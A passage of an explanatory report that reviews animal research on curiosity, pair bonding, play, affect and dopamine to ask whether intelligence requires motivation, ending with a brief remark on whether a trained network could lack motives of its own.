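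Play is somewhat more closely linked to brain size, but the evidence is mixed. *Do Big-Brained Animals Play More?* (Iwaniuk et al., 2001) found that mammalian orders with relatively large brains contained more playful species, but found little sign of such a link among species within an order. *Play behaviour, not tool using, relates to brain mass in a sample of birds* (Kaplan, 2020) reported that Australian birds that play, especially with one another, tend to have larger brains for their size. A long childhood could favour both play and a large brain, so neither result shows that intelligence makes animals playful. Rats play a great deal, and researchers have reported play even in octopuses and bumblebees.

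Wild and captive orangutans provide a sharper comparison because they belong to the same species. *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans* (Forss and colleagues, 2015) reports that, when presented with unfamiliar items, wild orangutans mostly kept away from them, while those in zoos soon approached and handled them. Captive orangutans are safe and well fed, have time to spare, and are used to people bringing them harmless new things. Their greater curiosity must come mainly from these conditions, since they have not had time to evolve a different brain.

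The kea that Smith and colleagues tested were also captive, and the researchers note that contact with people and with its own species can strongly affect how much curiosity an animal shows. It would be risky to infer how curious wild kea are from how often captive ones peek into a box.

Curiosity seems to affect how well orangutans solve problems. *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans* (Damerius et al., 2017) reports that captive orangutans that took more interest in an unfamiliar person also explored more and solved problems better. A related paper from the same year, *Curiosity boosts orang-utan problem-solving ability*, also links exploration to success. These are correlations, but curiosity could plausibly improve performance, because an orangutan has to touch a puzzle to solve it and learns how objects behave by handling them. An orangutan's measured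 ability may therefore rise with its curiosity while its capacity to learn stays the same.

This gives some support to functional dependence, since animals that explore little learn less by exploring. But it does not show that an intelligent animal has to be attracted to novelty. Wild orangutans eat a wide range of foods, some of which are hard to find or extract, and the young learn about them largely by watching their mothers closely and then trying the same things. They still need some motive to watch and practise, but they can learn a lot while leaving unfamiliar objects alone.

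## Social bonding and its chemistry

Attachment to particular individuals is a better candidate than curiosity for a motive that birds and mammals evolved separately. *What's in a Moment*, a review of pair bonding, estimates that about 90 per cent of bird species are monogamous, compared with 4 or 5 per cent of mammals and 15 per cent of primates. A pair bond is the lasting preference of two partners for each other. Biologists usually use "monogamy" to mean social monogamy, in which a male and a female live and breed together but may also mate with others. Lukas and Clutton-Brock (2013), in *The Evolution of Social Monogamy in Mammals*, estimated that mammals evolved social monogamy about 60 separate times, almost always from ancestors that lived alone. Monogamous voles and ravens therefore probably did not inherit monogamy from the common ancestor of birds and mammals, but they did inherit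 the hormones involved.

### The oxytocin family

Oxytocin and vasopressin are chains of nine amino acids that differ at only two positions. In mammals, oxytocin makes the womb contract during labour and triggers the release of milk, while vasopressin makes the kidneys retain water. Neurons in the hypothalamus also release both hormones into the brain, where they affect social behaviour and memory. Birds have mesotocin in place of oxytocin and vasotocin in place of vasopressin, each differing from its mammalian counterpart by one amino acid. A single ancestral gene seems to have duplicated in an early vertebrate, and birds and mammals inherited both copies. Octopuses also have a relative of oxytocin, so the family predates vertebrates.

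A hormone acts only on cells that have a receptor for it, so evolution can put an old hormone to a new use by changing which cells make the receptor. Most receptors in O'Connell and Hofmann's survey had fairly stable locations across species, but V1a, the main vasopressin receptor involved in bonding, seems to be an exception. Lim, Wang and colleagues noted in *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species* (2004) that no two species studied by then had the same distribution of V1a in the brain.

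### How one partner becomes rewarding

Much of the evidence comes from voles, because closely related species have very different social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, raise their young together and attack strangers, while meadow voles live alone and mate with several partners. To measure a bond, experimenters tether a vole's partner in one chamber and an unfamiliar vole of the same sex as the partner in another. They record how long the test vole huddles beside each over three hours.

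Prairie voles have far more V1a receptors than meadow voles in the ventral pallidum, a part of the reward system. Prairie voles also have more oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens than montane voles, another promiscuous species. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* reports that the montane vole's oxytocin receptors are concentrated instead in regions that control innate sexual behaviour. Dopamine receptors are distributed similarly in prairie and meadow voles.

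Lim and colleagues propose that a bond forms through ordinary reward learning, with the partner's smell as an unusual cue. Mating activates the reward system while the smell activates circuits that recognise individuals. Vasopressin receptors in the ventral forebrain help to link the two, so the vole learns to associate the reward with that smell, much as a rat learns to associate a light with food. A meadow vole also finds mating rewarding, but it has few of these receptors in the ventral forebrain, so it does not connect the reward to one female.

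Lim and colleagues tested this by using a virus to carry the prairie vole's receptor gene into the ventral pallidum of male meadow voles. In 11 males this roughly tripled the receptor density there, to about the prairie vole's level. Each male then spent 24 hours with a sexually receptive female before taking the partner test. All 11 huddled more with their partner than with the stranger, compared with 12 of the 20 control males. If each vole had an even chance of favouring its partner, all 11 would do so about once in 2,000 experiments. The controls included nine males whose injections had missed the ventral pallidum, but the researchers classed them as controls only after testing.

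A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor eliminated the new preference, as it does in prairie voles. The altered males approached pups sooner than the controls did and stayed near them longer, but they did not retrieve, groom or huddle with them more.

This is good evidence that an animal can gain an attachment without becoming more intelligent. The voles were already adults, and the experimenters changed the activity of one gene in one brain region. They did not test problem-solving, but there is no reason to think it improved. The hormone and the reward circuit are old, but a species can start to form pair bonds by connecting them differently.

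But no single gene explains monogamy. Lim and colleagues suggested that a stretch of repetitive DNA beside the receptor gene helps determine where the receptor appears. This stretch is long in prairie voles and almost absent in meadow voles. In *Mammalian Monogamy Is Not Controlled by a Single Gene*, Fink, Excoffier and Heckel (2006) found it in 23 of the 25 rodent species they examined, including many that are not monogamous.

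Differences in social behaviour between individual prairie voles do not closely follow receptor density either. According to Ophir (2017), in *Navigating Monogamy*, 25 to 30 per cent of prairie voles wander instead of settling with a mate, yet wanderers and residents have similar densities of V1a and oxytocin receptors. He suggests that natural selection has given nearly all prairie voles a brain that can bond, and that whether they bond depends on their circumstances. Vogel, Patisaul and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles*, likewise found only a weak association between receptor density and social behaviour.

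The receptor still matters in this species. *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species* reports that reducing it in the ventral pallidum eliminates partner preference in males. The receptor may matter less in other species. Lim and colleagues pointed out that monogamous California mice and marmosets also have more V1a receptors in the ventral forebrain than their promiscuous relatives, but *Individual Differences in Social Behavior and Cortical Vasopressin Receptor* concludes that the ventral pallidum mechanism does not seem to be general.

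### Voles without oxytocin receptors

Oxytocin had an even stronger reputation as the bonding hormone. Giving prairie voles oxytocin can make them bond without mating, and drugs that block its receptor prevent bonding. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues therefore expected voles without the receptor to bond poorly (*Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, 2023). They used CRISPR gene editing to create three separate lines of such voles and housed each animal with a mate for a week.

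Prairie voles without the oxytocin receptor still formed pair bonds. In all three mutant lines, both males and females huddled more with their partner than with a stranger, about as much as normal voles did. Mothers could also nurse, whereas mice without the receptor lose all their pups within a day of birth. However, fewer of the mutant voles' litters survived in one of the two lines tested, the surviving pups were lighter, and males in one line did not attack strangers significantly more than partners.

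Berendzen and colleagues suggest several ways to reconcile this with the drug experiments. The drugs may also affect other receptors, and oxytocin can act through the V1a receptor. Or the brain may compensate when it develops without the oxytocin receptor, in which case blocking the receptor in an adult would do more harm than never having it. They found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin production, but they could not rule out subtler compensation. Removing the receptor from adult voles would help distinguish between these explanations.

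The week of cohabitation was also long enough to hide a delay in bonding. In later experiments, voles without the receptor took about twice as long as normal voles to bond with a mate, according to Sanders, who reported on the research for UC Berkeley. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early effects differ by sex. Females without the receptor spent less time than normal females investigating an unfamiliar male, while males without it spent more time than normal males investigating an unfamiliar female, and none of them struck her. Once bonded, females with and without the receptor had similar activity in the nucleus accumbens when they sniffed their partner.

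Prairie voles also form selective friendships, and lacking the oxytocin receptor impairs these more than it impairs bonds with mates. In *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships* (2025), Black, Komatsu and colleagues tested voles housed with a companion instead of a mate. Normal voles preferred their companion to a stranger after one day, while those without the receptor took up to a week. The researchers then released established companions into connected rooms with other voles. Normal voles stayed near their companion for a while before mixing with the others, but those without the receptor mixed at once.

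In another test, voles had to press a lever to reach either a familiar animal or a stranger. Normal females worked harder for a familiar animal, whether it was a friend or a mate. Females without the oxytocin receptor worked harder for a mate but not for a friend. They also released less oxytocin in the nucleus accumbens, so they were not making up for the missing receptor by releasing more.

Oxytocin seems to make bonds form faster and more selectively, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for them. This makes it harder to trace the evolution of bonding through its chemistry. If a vole can still bond without the oxytocin receptor, bonds in two species could have the same evolutionary origin but different chemistry.

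Annaliese Beery, who led the friendship study, suspects that friendships came before pair bonds in voles. Most of the vole species her group has tested prefer familiar companions, but only a couple are monogamous. If she is right, the prairie vole's pair bond is a recent extension of an older preference for familiar animals.

### Mesotocin in finches and jays

Zebra finches allow a fairer comparison with prairie voles than most birds do, because they readily form lasting pairs in captivity. In *Oxytocin-like Receptors Mediate Pair Bonding in a Socially Monogamous Songbird*, Klatt and Goodson (2013) continuously infused the brains of male and female finches with saline or a drug that blocks mammalian oxytocin receptors. They watched the birds in a colony twice a day for three days. Finches given the drug took longer to pair, were paired in fewer observation sessions, formed fewer stable pairs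 and preened other birds less.

The effect was selective, so the drug had not simply made the finches inactive. When Klatt and Goodson analysed the sexes separately, the effect was statistically significant in females, but males showed only a trend in the same direction. Three days is also a short time to study a bond that can last for life, and a treatment that delays pairing can look like one that prevents it, as the altered voles show. The drug's target is also uncertain because a compound designed for mammalian receptors may bind to several of the related receptors in birds.

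Mesotocin also affects sociability outside the pair. In *Mesotocin and Nonapeptide Receptors Promote Estrildid Flocking Behavior*, Goodson and colleagues (2009) found that blocking its receptors made zebra finches spend less time with large groups and familiar companions, while extra mesotocin had the opposite effect. Across five finch species, typical group size was related to the distribution of receptors in the lateral septum, a region of the social behaviour network. As in the voles, related species with the same hormone but different receptor patterns have different social lives. However, the receptors that vary with group size are in a different region from those in the vole findings, and the finch species differ in flocking rather than in whether they form pairs.

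Related work has been done on a more intelligent bird, the pinyon jay, a highly social member of the crow family. In *Mesotocin Influences Pinyon Jay Prosociality*, Duque and colleagues (2018) let jays choose between delivering food to another jay and delivering it to an empty cage. The jays tended to feed the other bird when they got food themselves either way, but showed no such preference when they got nothing. A high dose of the hormone mesotocin, given through the nostrils, made them more likely to feed the other bird. The hormone might have made them care more about the other jay's welfare, but it might instead have made them pay more attention to their companion or want food to arrive near it.

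The same laboratory also tested whether mesotocin affects bonding. In *The Role of Mesotocin on Social Bonding in Pinyon Jays* (2020), Duque and colleagues gave same-sex pairs saline, mesotocin or an oxytocin blocker and repeatedly put them together. Neither drug changed how close the birds stayed to each other, then or later in a group of four. The doses may have been wrong, and distance is a crude measure of a relationship. Still, the evidence that mesotocin influences generosity in pinyon jays is stronger than the evidence that it forms bonds.

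### Did monogamy use the same genes each time?

Young, Ferkin and colleagues (2019), in *Conserved transcriptomic profiles underpin monogamy across vertebrates*, compared gene activity in the brains of breeding males from five pairs of related species. Each pair had one monogamous species and one that was not, and the pairs came from deer mice, voles, songbirds, poison frogs and cichlid fish. The researchers reported that the activity of many of the same genes changed in the same direction as species in these groups became monogamous, and proposed a universal mechanism for the evolution of monogamy in vertebrates.

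In Jiang and Zhang (2019), in *Parallel transcriptomic changes in the origins of divergent monogamous vertebrates?*, two biologists objected that chance could explain the overlap. A simplified calculation shows why this is a concern. Suppose each gene is equally likely to be more or less active in the monogamous member of a pair, and the five pairs are independent. The probability that a gene changes in the same direction in all five is

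2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16

Among 2,000 such genes, about 125 would therefore agree perfectly even if none were related to monogamy. A list of matching genes is evidence for a shared mechanism only if it is longer than chance would produce, or if the changes are unusually large.

The original team replied that Jiang and Zhang had themselves found 15 genes with large changes in the same direction, more than expected by chance, and argued that nobody yet knows the right baseline for such comparisons. Both sides could be partly right, because evolution might reuse a few genes even if no single genetic pattern underlies monogamy in every species.

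Another limit is that the team pooled brain tissue from three males of each species, so it could not measure how much individuals differ. Monogamous and promiscuous species also tend to differ in paternal care and territorial defence, and either could change gene activity. The result suggests, but does not establish, that the frog, the finch and the vole have the same motive.

### Pair bonds and brain size

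If the same conditions favour both bonding and intelligence, pair-bonding species should tend to have larger brains than their relatives. *The Evolution of the Social Brain* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2007) compared birds, carnivores, hoofed mammals, bats and primates, and reported that outside the primates, relative brain size was mainly related to pair bonding. Shultz and Dunbar argued that partners have to coordinate their behaviour and keep track of each other's needs, which demands more intelligence than living in a loose flock or herd. The claim is now standard enough that *Structural connectivity of the fore- and mid-brain in prairie voles* states in its introduction that pair-bonding species have the largest brains.

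In *Cognitive Adaptations of Social Bonding in Birds*, Emery, Seed and colleagues (2007) noted that birds with lifelong bonds tend to have the largest brains for their size. These include corvids and parrots, but also geese and albatrosses, which are not known for problem-solving. The researchers suggested that the quality of the relationship matters, and that the partnerships of rooks and jackdaws resemble the alliances of primates and dolphins.

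In a much larger analysis of 1,886 species, *Sociality, Ecology and Developmental Constraints Predict Variation in Brain Size Across Birds*, Hardie and Cooney (2023) found that how a species forages and how developed its chicks are at hatching had strong effects on brain size. Social bonding also had an effect, but not in the direction that Shultz and Dunbar's argument predicts. The results varied greatly between groups of birds, so a study's result may depend on which species it includes.

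Even where bonding and brain size are correlated, the reason may be the energy that parents and other helpers provide, rather than the cognitive demands of a relationship. Growing a large brain takes a lot of energy, which young animals cannot easily supply themselves. Isler and van Schaik (2012), in *Allomaternal Care, Life History and Brain Size Evolution in Mammals*, found in 445 species that brains tend to be larger where fathers or other helpers assist the mother, although primates are an exception. Griesser and colleagues (2023), in *Parental Provisioning Drives Brain Size in Birds*, found in 1,176 species that the amount parents invest in feeding their young strongly predicts relative brain size, and that adding social and ecological factors improved the prediction only slightly.

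Pair bonding could help a large brain to evolve by keeping two parents at the nest. The two traits would then be selected together, without intelligence causing attachment or being necessary for it. The causation could also run the other way, because large-brained young that need years of feeding give their parents a reason to stay together.

The conditions that favour bonding do not always favour intelligence. According to *The neural circuits of monogamous behavior*, monogamy suits prairie voles because good territories and food are scarce where they live, while meadow and montane voles have plenty of both. Scattered food is also one of the pressures that Seed and colleagues proposed to explain the intelligence of corvids and apes. In prairie voles, this pressure seems to have favoured attachment without producing problem-solving like a crow's.

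Great apes are the hardest case to reconcile with a link between pair bonds and intelligence. Chimpanzees mate promiscuously and orangutans live mostly alone, while gibbons, which are less closely related to humans than either, usually live in pairs. Crows and parrots do form pair bonds, but this is only weak evidence of a link, because about 90 per cent of birds are monogamous. Even if intelligence always brought pair bonding, an intelligent bird would be only about 1.1 times (1/0.9) as likely to form pair bonds as a bird chosen at random.

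Shultz and Dunbar answer that primates extended the kind of relationship other animals have with mates to other members of their group. Chimpanzees do have lasting friendships, and Crockford, Wittig and colleagues (2013), in *Urinary Oxytocin and Social Bonding in Related and Unrelated Wild Chimpanzees*, found that chimpanzees had higher oxytocin levels after grooming with a close companion than after grooming with another chimpanzee. This supports a broader claim about attachment but also makes it harder to test. If friendships count as well as pair bonds, biologists have to look for friendships in less intelligent animals too, and most of the vole species in Beery's early trials form friendships.

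## Animals in which intelligence and motives come apart

A clever animal with no attachments would be strong evidence that intelligence does not bring attachment with it. Octopuses come closest, since biologists usually rate them the most intelligent invertebrates and most octopuses live alone. They are also a more independent case of intelligence than crows, because they evolved in the sea and their line split from ours about 550 million years ago, long before birds and mammals separated. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was probably a small worm-like animal with a simple nervous system.

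### Octopuses

Fiorito and colleagues (1990), in *Problem Solving Ability of Octopus vulgaris*, found that octopuses could open a jar to reach a crab inside. Finn, Tregenza and Norman (2009), in *Defensive Tool Use in a Coconut-Carrying Octopus*, filmed wild octopuses carrying halves of coconut shells across the sea floor and later hiding inside them. Octopuses have not taken most of the tests on which crows and apes perform well, so we don't know how they would compare.

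A typical octopus mother guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. The young fend for themselves, and most live for only a year or two. Octopuses sometimes eat each other. Tricarico and colleagues (2011) found in *I Know My Neighbour* that common octopuses treat familiar individuals differently from strangers. Most octopuses are solitary, but some gather at sites off Australia, and mating pairs of the larger Pacific striped octopus may share a den for days. No one has documented a lasting bond in any octopus.

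Octopuses can nevertheless manage partners. For *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups*, Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues (2024) filmed day octopuses hunting with several species of reef fish in the Red Sea and reconstructed the animals' movements in 13 hunts. When one animal set off, either another followed or the first gave up and came back. Goatfish started most of the moves that others followed, in effect proposing places to hunt. The octopus in effect decided whether and when to go. It had the most influence over whether a move succeeded, because fish tended to follow if it moved and to turn back if it stayed.

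The octopuses also punched fish, especially blacktip groupers, which lie in ambush and do little of the searching. They punched less when blue goatfish, the most active leaders, were in the group. The fish accompanying them affected how they hunted. An octopus searches by spreading the web between its arms over a rock or coral and feeling for prey underneath.

| Hunting party | Searches with the web per 100 seconds | Average length of a search |
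|---|---|---|
| Octopus alone | 7.6 | 4.6 seconds |
| With blacktip groupers | 4.7 | 7.4 seconds |
| With blue goatfish | 2.4 | 13.8 seconds |

In a field experiment, octopuses covered baited structures for longer than empty ones, so long searches probably mean more food. Sampaio and colleagues suggest that the fish also save the octopus effort. But multiplying the two columns shows that the octopus spent about a third of its time searching in all three cases, so any benefit probably comes from what it finds. Nobody assigned fish to octopuses at random, so blue goatfish may just prefer places with more prey.

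Sampaio and colleagues see hallmarks of social competence in this behavior, which seems fair, since an octopus that punches the groupers and follows up the goatfish's finds is responding to what each partner does. Hunger is enough to explain why it does this. An animal can therefore have some of the social intelligence that people associate with friendship without any evident wish for company.

Edsinger and Dölen (2018) reported signs that octopuses might have a dormant wish for company. They put four octopuses, one at a time, into a tank with an object in a container at one end and a male octopus in a container at the other. On MDMA (ecstasy), which makes people and rodents more sociable, the octopuses spent longer near the male than before. MDMA acts largely through serotonin, so Edsinger and Dölen concluded that octopuses and vertebrates have both kept serotonin's role in social behaviour.

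The experiment can't support that conclusion. Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior* that no octopus received a placebo between the two trials, so the change may have come from repeated testing. Three of the four had already met the same male in an earlier experiment, and Edsinger and Dölen reused those results as the baseline without saying so. By the last trial, these octopuses may have learned that a caged male was no threat. Edsinger and Dölen also counted extensive contact with the underside of the body as a social response, but octopuses examine objects the same way. Even without these flaws, four octopuses are too few. If each were equally likely to spend more or less time near the male, all four would spend more time there by chance in one experiment out of 16.

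Octopuses do seem to have some of the other motives that this report has described in crows and apes. In *Exploration, Play, and Habituation in Octopuses*, Mather and Anderson (1999) gave eight giant Pacific octopuses a floating pill bottle. Two of them repeatedly squirted water at the bottle, which drifted back on the tank's current. Two animals out of eight is limited evidence, but the behaviour fits Hutt's distinction between exploring a toy and playing with it.

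The evidence that octopuses have a lasting aversion to injury is better. Animals can react to damage by reflex, without anything like suffering, so researchers look for longer effects on behaviour and choices. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* lists criteria such as guarding the wound, changing preferences for places, and giving something up to get pain relief. Crook (2021), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus*, injected acetic acid into one arm of each octopus and confined the animal to the chamber it had originally preferred. The octopuses avoided that chamber afterwards, whereas those injected with saline did not. Injured octopuses also came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic, but uninjured ones did not. According to IFLScience's *octopuses may feel pain physically and emotionally similar to mammals*,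 the acid caused prolonged nerve activity, which the anaesthetic quickly silenced.

The octopus experiment gives good evidence of lasting negative affect. In Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain*, Crook argues further that the octopuses must have compared how they felt in the two chambers, which she thinks takes a lot of conscious processing. *Octopuses Have Affective Pain Experience* (D'Angelo, 2021) suggests that the work may have settled whether invertebrates have the emotional side of pain. Bumblebees can also learn to prefer a place because of what happened there, so both claims go too far.

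An octopus explores, sometimes plays, and learns to avoid what hurt it, but it doesn't form lasting bonds. This counts heavily against the claim that intelligence always brings attachment. The best reply is that intelligence brings attachment only above some threshold, which ravens and chimpanzees have passed and octopuses have not. That could be true, but anyone who makes this reply should specify the threshold in advance. Joint selection doesn't require a threshold, because it already predicts that an intelligent, solitary animal could do without attachment.

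### Affect-like states in bees

A bumblebee has roughly a million neurons, compared with more than a billion in a crow, so bees should show no affect if affect requires a large brain.

Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022), in *Do bumble bees play?*, connected a nest to a feeding area with a clear path that had loose wooden balls on one side and fixed balls on the other. The bees could walk straight to the food, but 45 of them rolled balls 910 times in total, and one bee did so 117 times. After their first roll, they entered the area with loose balls 1,467 times and the area with fixed ones 952 times. They never probed the balls for nectar or tried to mate with them, and they rolled the balls in all directions, so they were probably not clearing a path. Young bees rolled balls more than old ones did, just as young mammals tend to play more.

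Galpayage Dona and colleagues tested whether rolling was rewarding by letting 42 other bees reach their food through chambers that were sometimes blue and sometimes yellow, with balls in only one colour. When later given a choice between the two colours, the bees tended to enter the one that had contained balls (p = 0.026). The other chamber had been empty, so this test can't show whether the bees liked rolling or liked places with objects in them. The comparison with fixed balls makes rolling the more likely explanation.

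Bees can also seem optimistic. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) describe a judgement bias test in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, in which bumblebees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar water flew sooner to an ambiguous colour. The effect depended on dopamine. Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* that the sugar also helped the bees resume foraging sooner after a simulated predator attack.

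*Do Insects Have Emotions?* offers a simpler explanation, that the sugar increased the bees' appetite. The shift in response curves described earlier is another possibility, and follow-up experiments in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* support it. When the researchers changed the training so that bees no longer favoured colours beyond the rewarded one, bees that had received sugar no longer differed from bees that had not.

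Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Positive affective contagion in bumblebees*, dealt with part of the problem by giving bees a choice between a large and a small reward, as Brilot and colleagues had done with starlings. When shown an ambiguous colour, bees that were expected to be in a good mood tended to choose the maze arm they associated with the richer sugar solution.

Good moods also reportedly spread between bees. After about half a minute with a bee that had just drunk sugar water, other bees flew to an ambiguous colour as quickly as if they had drunk it themselves. In *Shared feelings?*, Mendl (2026) points out that this didn't happen in the dark, so scent alone is not enough. It did happen through a long transparent partition but not through a short one, for reasons that are still unclear. Ants may differ, since *Optimistic ants*, by Wenig, Kapfinger and colleagues, reports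 an optimistic bias but no contagion.

Ravens did not show positive contagion in a test similar to one in which bees did. The tests differed too much to rank the two animals, but if this kind of response depended on intelligence, it would be odd for a bee to succeed where a raven fails.

These results may not reflect emotion. Insects given shocks they can't escape may later stop trying to escape, even when they can. In mammals this behaviour, called learned helplessness, looks a lot like despair, but Chittka and colleagues note that experimenters have also produced it in decapitated cockroaches. They doubt that antidepressants would help an animal whose brain is disconnected, though these drugs relieve similar states in some intact insects. Baciadonna and colleagues credit insects with learning concepts and handling numbers. The bee evidence therefore suggests that affect doesn't require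 a large brain or crow-like problem-solving, but it leaves open whether affect requires some intelligence.

### Tame foxes, dogs and wolves

Breeders have changed what an animal wants without trying to change how well it thinks. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes in Siberia for tameness alone. *Early Canid Domestication* (1999), by his colleague Lyudmila Trut, describes the procedure. Experimenters tested how each young fox reacted to people and let only the tamest breed, typically no more than about one male in 20 and one female in five. After some 40 years, most of the pups were eager for human contact, whimpering for attention and licking their handlers. They also developed fear later than ordinary foxes and had lower levels of stress hormones.

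Lord and colleagues (2020), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes to Canadian fur farms, where people had already bred foxes for decades, so they weren't wild to begin with. That weakens claims about how quickly people can domesticate a wild animal. It matters less here, because Belyaev's team also kept foxes they did not select for tameness, and the selected line still became far friendlier than those.

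The friendlier foxes also did better on a test of social intelligence. For *Social Cognitive Evolution in Captive Foxes Is a By-Product of Experimental Domestication*, Hare and colleagues (2005) hid food and then gestured toward it. Tame fox kits found the food as well as dog puppies did, and better than kits from the unselected line, although nobody had bred either line for this skill. Hare and colleagues concluded that the improvement was a by-product of selection against fear and aggression.

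Selection may have given the tame fox kits a new ability to follow human gestures, or it may have reduced the fear that kept them from using an ability they already had. A nervous kit has to watch the person in case she comes closer, so it may miss where she is pointing even if it can use a gesture as well as a relaxed kit can. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need ordinary foxes that were as comfortable with people as the tame ones, and even long habituation may never make them so.

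In *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs*, Salomons and colleagues (2021) compared dog and wolf puppies, ensuring that the wolves had more contact with people. The dog puppies were still more attracted to humans and better at following their gestures. The two performed similarly on tests that did not depend on people, such as memory and self-control. Domestication seems to have changed whom the animals approach and attend to more than it changed their general ability, at least at that age.

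A preference for human help can also make a dog look less intelligent. In *A Simple Reason for a Big Difference* (Miklósi and colleagues, 2003), hand-raised wolves and dogs both learned to get food by opening a bin or pulling a rope. When the experimenters secretly made the task impossible, the dogs soon looked back at the person behind them, while the wolves mostly kept trying. In *When Dogs Look Back* (Udell, 2015), most of the wolves opened a puzzle box that required some persistence, but almost none of the dogs did. A researcher who used only the box would conclude that wolves are more intelligent than dogs, which is the opposite of what they would conclude from pointing tests.

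Dogs and wolves differ in more than motivation. Dogs have smaller brains than wolves of the same size. In *Importance of a Species' Socioecology* (2017), Marshall-Pescini and colleagues found that pairs of wolves were far better than pairs of dogs at pulling both ends of a rope at the same time to reach food. The wolves may have coordinated better, or the dogs may have been reluctant to crowd each other near food.

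### Wanting and knowing inside one brain

Comparisons between species always involve many differences at once, but Richard Palmiter's laboratory in Seattle produced a much more specific change in mice. In *Dopamine-Deficient Mice Are Severely Hypoactive, Adipsic, and Aphagic* (1995), Zhou and Palmiter described mice whose dopamine neurons could not make dopamine. The mice looked normal at birth, but within a few weeks they hardly moved, and they starved with food within reach. A daily injection of L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, got them eating for several hours and kept them alive.

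Mice without dopamine could still like a reward and learn where to find it, but they did little to get it. In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards* (2005), Robinson, Palmiter and colleagues trained such mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. The mice barely explored, so the researchers gave some of them caffeine, which made them active without restoring dopamine. Those mice did not reliably go for the food, but once L-DOPA restored their dopamine, their choices showed that they had already learned where it was. In *Reward without Dopamine* (2003), Cannon and Palmiter found that mice without dopamine prefer sweet liquid to water when they drink.

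This is a problem for the theory that dopamine's main function is to drive learning. Defenders can reply that finding food in one arm of a maze is simple enough for other systems to handle, and some kinds of learning do suffer without dopamine. *Dopamine Is Necessary for Cue-Dependent Fear Conditioning* (Fadok, Dickerson and Palmiter, 2009) found that mice lacking dopamine did not learn to fear a signal that predicted a shock. The maze results therefore prove that an animal can know where food is, need it badly, and not go and get it, but not that learning in general is independent of motivation.

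Baciadonna and colleagues describe research that found a similar effect in fruit flies. Prolonged vibration made the flies walk less, court less and respond less to sugar, though they still moved towards light. They could evidently still move and react, but they had lost much of their interest in rewards. Serotonin and dopamine levels in their brains also fell, and antidepressants restored both the levels and the behaviour.

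Some people with damage to the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, become profoundly apathetic. *Pure Psychic Akinesia with Bilateral Lesions of Basal Ganglia* (Laplane et al., 1984) describes patients who would sit for hours doing nothing if left alone. They were not paralysed, and they could do things when asked, including take an intelligence test. Patients like these often report that their minds are empty when no one is talking to them.

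In *Disconnecting Force from Money*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) asked such patients to squeeze a handle for sums of money that varied from trial to trial. Healthy people squeeze harder for more money. The patients hardly adjusted their effort to the amount, although they could squeeze harder when told to. Changes in the sweating of their skin indicated that larger sums still affected them, so, as with the mice, the reward registered but didn't lead to effort.

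Apathy often comes with poorer planning or memory, particularly in dementia, so most apathetic patients have not lost motivation alone. Even those whose intellect was least impaired had grown up with normal motivation and acquired their language, knowledge and skills before the injury. Their cases show that an intelligent adult can keep much of what he has learned after losing the drive to use it, but not that a child born without any drive would become intelligent.

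### No known intelligence without motivation

Motivation without much intelligence is common. Hens, lizards and flies all pursue food and avoid harm. Intelligence also occurs with different motives. An octopus lacks a raven's attachments, wolves and dogs of similar ability differ in what they want from people, and researchers produced pair bonds in voles by changing one gene's activity. But nobody has found an intelligent species that wants nothing. The closest cases are injured or genetically altered individuals, which depend on others to keep them alive.

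Every intelligent animal species has some motivation, but this is barely evidence that intelligence requires motivation. If intelligence does require it, the chance of observing this is 1. If it doesn't, the chance is still very close to 1, because natural selection would have eliminated any line of animals that had no motivation to eat or mate. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 to 1.

Crows, octopuses and bees may have evolved their intelligence separately, but all of them descend from animals that already had to find food and avoid danger. Studying even many more animal species would add almost no evidence about whether intelligence brings motivation with it, because in all of them motives came before intelligence.

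A trained network has no such ancestry, and it doesn't have to feed itself or reproduce to stay in use. People can supply its electricity and choose its tasks, much as Palmiter's laboratory supplied the L-DOPA. The lack of intelligent but unmotivated animals is therefore weak evidence about whether a network could be intelligent without motives of its own. Actual networks might still have motives, because training might produce them for reasons unrelated to survival.

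We might also fail to recognise intelligence without motivation in an animal. A mouse that has learned a maze but will not walk to the food gets the same score as a mouse that has learned nothing. In Palmiter's laboratory, researchers could see the difference only after injecting the mice with L-DOPA.

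## Whether intelligence needs motivation

Comparing animals cannot settle whether intelligence needs motivation, because every animal inherited motives from ancestors that could not have survived without them. That leaves arguments about how intelligence arises and works. Four of the main ones concern natural selection, human decisions, learning, and how a mind judges what is relevant. They give some reason to think an intelligent system needs a motive of some kind, but very little to think it needs any particular one.

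### Natural selection

The argument from natural selection is short:

1. Brains are expensive, so selection favours thinking only if it improves what an animal does.
2. Thinking improves what an animal does only if the animal values some outcomes more than others.
3. Natural selection therefore cannot produce an intelligent animal without motivation.

Suppose one of two bushes has berries containing 10 units of energy, the other has none, and working out which one has them uses 1 unit. An animal that works it out and wants the berries gains 10 − 1 = 9 units. An animal that works it out but doesn't care about the berries picks a bush at random and gains 5 − 1 = 4 units on average. A less intelligent animal that picks at random without working anything out gains 5 on average, so selection would favour it over the intelligent but indifferent one.

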